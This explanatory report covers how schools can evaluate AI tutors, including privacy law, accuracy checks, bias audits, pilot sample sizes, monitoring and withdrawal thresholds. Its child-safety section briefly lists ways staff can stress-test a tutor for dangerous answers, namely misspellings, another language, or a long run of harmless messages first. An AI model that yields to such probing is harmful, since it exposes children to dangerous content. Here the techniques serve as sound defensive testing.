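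The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before they knowingly collect data online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. The FTC tightened its rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies must limit how long they keep children's data and get separate consent before passing it to others to train AI. The law does not protect students aged 13 and over.

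The Department of Education told districts in July 2025 that they could spend federal grants on AI tutoring as long as educators stay in charge and the tools comply with privacy law. The letter did not set any tests for the tools.

State laws fill some of the gaps. New York bans the sale of students' data and requires security terms in suppliers' contracts, and California bars education companies from using students' data for targeted advertising. Since January 2026, California has also required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI. That law probably doesn't cover a tutor limited to schoolwork. Ohio required every school district to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026.

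### Evidence of learning is optional

None of these rules requires a supplier to show that students learn more with its tutor, or even that they learn no less. England's standards come closest. They expect developers to back claims with "robust and transparent evidence" and to publish a plan for tracking the product's effect on children's development, including outcome measures. But a supplier that claims only to offer "support" has little to prove, and the standards don't require the measures to include a test that students take without AI.

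Under the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, US schools can spend federal school-improvement grants only on programs supported by research, although a correlational study that adjusts for differences between students can be enough. The Goblins study in Arizona, which compared keen users with similar students, was roughly of this type.

The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) concludes that generative AI's effect on learning depends on how students use it. The AI Act, however, has no test of whether a tutor leads students to use it well. The Commission's advice to teachers covers student data and human oversight, but it is not binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

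### What developers publish about their own tests

Publication is mostly voluntary, so companies differ widely in what they publish. Google has published two randomized trials of its tutoring models, though neither shows what happens when a student uses Gemini alone. Eedi registered its second trial publicly, which makes a disappointing result harder to hide.

The detailed figures on how students used Khanmigo came from outside researchers. OpenAI has published its study of how ChatGPT responds to different names, and when it launched study mode, it warned that the feature would make mistakes. Carnegie Learning's summary of its bias audit gives no figures.

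Developers of the underlying models also publish safety reports, often called system cards, with major releases. These cover topics such as harmful content, but even a good one is weak evidence about the tutor students use, because the tutor adds its own instructions, course materials and filters to the model.

A school can ask the supplier which model version each result comes from, how many students took part, what the comparison group did, and whether students took the final test without AI. A supplier that can't answer may not have done the studies, in which case the school would have to do them.

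### Checks before any student logs in

A school should start with the quickest checks, such as accuracy, and stop if the tutor fails one. Teachers can collect 300 questions from their own lessons, including the wrong answers their students usually give, type them in as a student would and mark the replies. At a minute each, that takes five hours. Even if all 300 replies are correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 percent.

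Some test conversations should be long, and in some the teacher should argue for a wrong answer, because tutors often do worse in both cases than on a single clear question. Accuracy tests only show that the tutor knows the material and can respond to common mistakes.

Teachers can use the same replies to score the teaching, checking only whether the tutor found the mistake and left the student something to do. An LLM judge can score many more replies if teachers check a sample. Since nobody has shown that higher scores lead to more learning, the scores are better for rejecting a tutor that gives answers away than for choosing between two decent ones.

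A paired-cue audit should use the student data the school plans to send to the tutor. If the supplier asks for each student's first language and special needs, staff can ask the tutor the same questions while changing only those details, then compare the explanations for length, difficulty and completeness. The audit can show that the explanations differ, but not whether the difference helps or harms students. If the school can't justify the difference, it can stop sending that information.

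To test child safety, staff can pose as students and ask for dangerous information directly, then with misspellings, in another language, or after twenty harmless messages about algebra. They should also write a message that suggests self-harm and check that an alert reaches the safeguarding lead, including on a Saturday night.

Staff also need to know how many false alarms to expect. If 1,000 students each have five conversations a week and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, it will produce about 50 false alarms. If five students mention a real danger that week and the software catches four, staff will get about 54 alerts, only four of them real. A stricter filter isn't always safer, because people who receive mostly false alarms may stop reading alerts carefully.

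These tests can't rule out rare failures. They also reveal almost nothing about emotional dependence, which develops over weeks and which only monitoring can detect.

### How large a pilot has to be

A pilot measures learning only if it has a comparison group and a test that students take without help, preferably with a second test some weeks later. It also needs many students, because the differences between students' scores are far larger than the effect of most tutors, so two small groups can easily differ by chance.

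Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.10 SD. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, which means that a trial would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. If they assign students individually, the number needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,570

In the sample-size formula, the 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for an effect to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. If only half the students use the tutor and the rest gain nothing, the average effect is halved. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, a school then needs four times as many students to detect it.

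Schools often have to assign whole classes, since students can share a tutor with classmates and a teacher can't easily run two lessons at once. But classmates have the same teacher and often similar ability, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 unrelated students. Researchers measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and classes have 25 students, the trial needs 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6 times as many students as it would if they were assigned individually, or about 7,200 in each group.

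Using scores from before the pilot greatly reduces these numbers. Researchers can predict part of this year's result from each student's score last year, then compare only what remains. Earlier scores often predict differences between classes especially well, because individual students' good and bad days cancel out in a class average. The table shows what a trial would need in order to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, depending on how well earlier scores predict later ones.

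| Who gets assigned | What earlier scores predict | Classes per group | Students per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual students | Not used | n/a | 1,570 |
| Individual students | Half of the variation | n/a | 785 |
| Whole classes | Not used | 289 | about 7,200 |
| Whole classes | Half of the variation, both within and between classes | 145 | about 3,600 |
| Whole classes | Half within classes and 80 percent between them | 74 | about 1,850 |

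No single school can run a trial of that size. If a school individually assigned 200 students and had earlier scores that predicted half the variation in later ones, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 0.28 SD. It would detect a loss like the 0.84 SD loss in mathematics in the Chinese county, but could easily miss one like the loss of about 0.18 SD in Turkey. With eight classes, four per group, that minimum rises to a little over 0.5 SD, even with the most predictive earlier scores in the table.

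A small pilot with no significant difference therefore doesn't show that a tutor is harmless. If both groups of 100 had the same average, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.20 SD to a gain of 0.20 SD. Schools that want a clearer answer have to pool their classes. A large district, or several schools that use the same tutor and test, might reach 148 classes.

### Monitoring, retesting and withdrawal

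After launch, the tutor's logs show how often students use it, how long they stay and how often they ask for finished work. The logs can't show whether students are learning, since practice scores can rise while exam scores don't, as happened in Turkey. A school also has to track scores on unassisted tests and compare them with scores from classes or years without the tutor. That comparison is weaker than a trial because the teachers, students and exams also differ. Students may use another chatbot at home, which the school's logs don't record.

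Staff should read a random sample of ordinary conversations as well as those the software flags, because only the random sample can reveal what the software misses. This reduces students' privacy. Under England's standards, suppliers should store only the data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and restrict who can see it. Students might also ask fewer embarrassing questions if they know a teacher may read them.

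The supplier may replace the model at any time, perhaps with a cheaper one. Under England's standards, suppliers should test new versions before release, but a school can't assume a newer model is better for its purposes, as tests of the University of Wollongong's law chatbot showed. A contract can require advance notice of a change and time to test the new version.

The school should keep its original 300 questions and use them to compare the old and new models question by question. If the new model gets six questions wrong that the old one got right, and corrects none of the old one's errors, the change is probably for the worse. If the models were equally good, six differences would all favor the same model only about 3 times in 100. The school should also repeat the safety scripts and the audit, because a more accurate model can still be easier to trick.

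None of the rules described here sets a failure level at which a school must stop using a tutor. A school should set one before launch, while it has spent little money and built few lessons around the product. Some failures should lead to immediate suspension, such as a self-harm message that never reaches the safeguarding lead. A school might also suspend the tutor if more than 2 percent of sampled replies are wrong.

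A threshold for learning is harder to set because results from small pilots are noisy. Suppose the school with 200 students withdraws the tutor if the group using it scores at least 0.20 SD lower than the group without it. The school would wrongly withdraw a harmless tutor only about 2 times in 100, but it would catch a tutor that really lowers scores by 0.20 SD only half the time. With a threshold of 0.10 SD, it would catch the harmful tutor about 84 times in 100 and wrongly withdraw the harmless one about 16 times. The lower threshold makes more sense where students have little to gain from the tutor.

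### Release first or test first?

One argument for releasing tutors quickly is that students already have chatbots. While a school spends two years testing a tutor with guardrails, its students may be using a chatbot that has none. Another argument is that trial results soon go out of date.

A pilot can also miss rare faults. If a tutor says something harmful in one conversation in 5,000, there is only about a one in three chance that this will happen in a pilot with 2,000 conversations. In a product with 100,000 conversations a week, it would happen about 20 times a week. Laboratory tests of a model's answers also can't show how much students will use a tutor. Khan Academy rebuilt its classroom product after seeing how little students used Khanmigo.

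The argument for running trials before a wider rollout is that ordinary use doesn't reveal the most important harm, which is that students learn less. Neither the students in Turkey nor the teachers in the Chinese county noticed it. A developer that tracks usage and ratings could see both rise while students learned less. Students can't get a lost school year back, and once every class has the tutor, there is no comparison group left. The University of Maryland held back its campus-wide launch after a trial with unclear results.

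People who disagree about AI tutors often compare them with different alternatives. If a school's tutor replaces unrestricted ChatGPT, it can be worth having even if students learn no more with it than with a textbook. If students use it in addition to ChatGPT, or in place of time with a good teacher, it has to do better than a textbook. A school can find out which applies by asking students what else they use.

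They also disagree about how long a result stays true. Error rates change with each new model, but students' habits depend less on the model, so trials of those habits are worth running even if the model changes before they end.

Schools can often test a tutor while they release it by drawing lots for which classes get it first, much as the GPTutor trial at Carnegie Mellon staggered students' access. The later classes serve as the comparison group until they get the tutor too. With a one-term delay, a school can measure only one term of learning, so a school worried about slow losses like those in China needs to wait longer before giving every class the tutor. The accuracy and child-safety checks still have to come before the first class starts.
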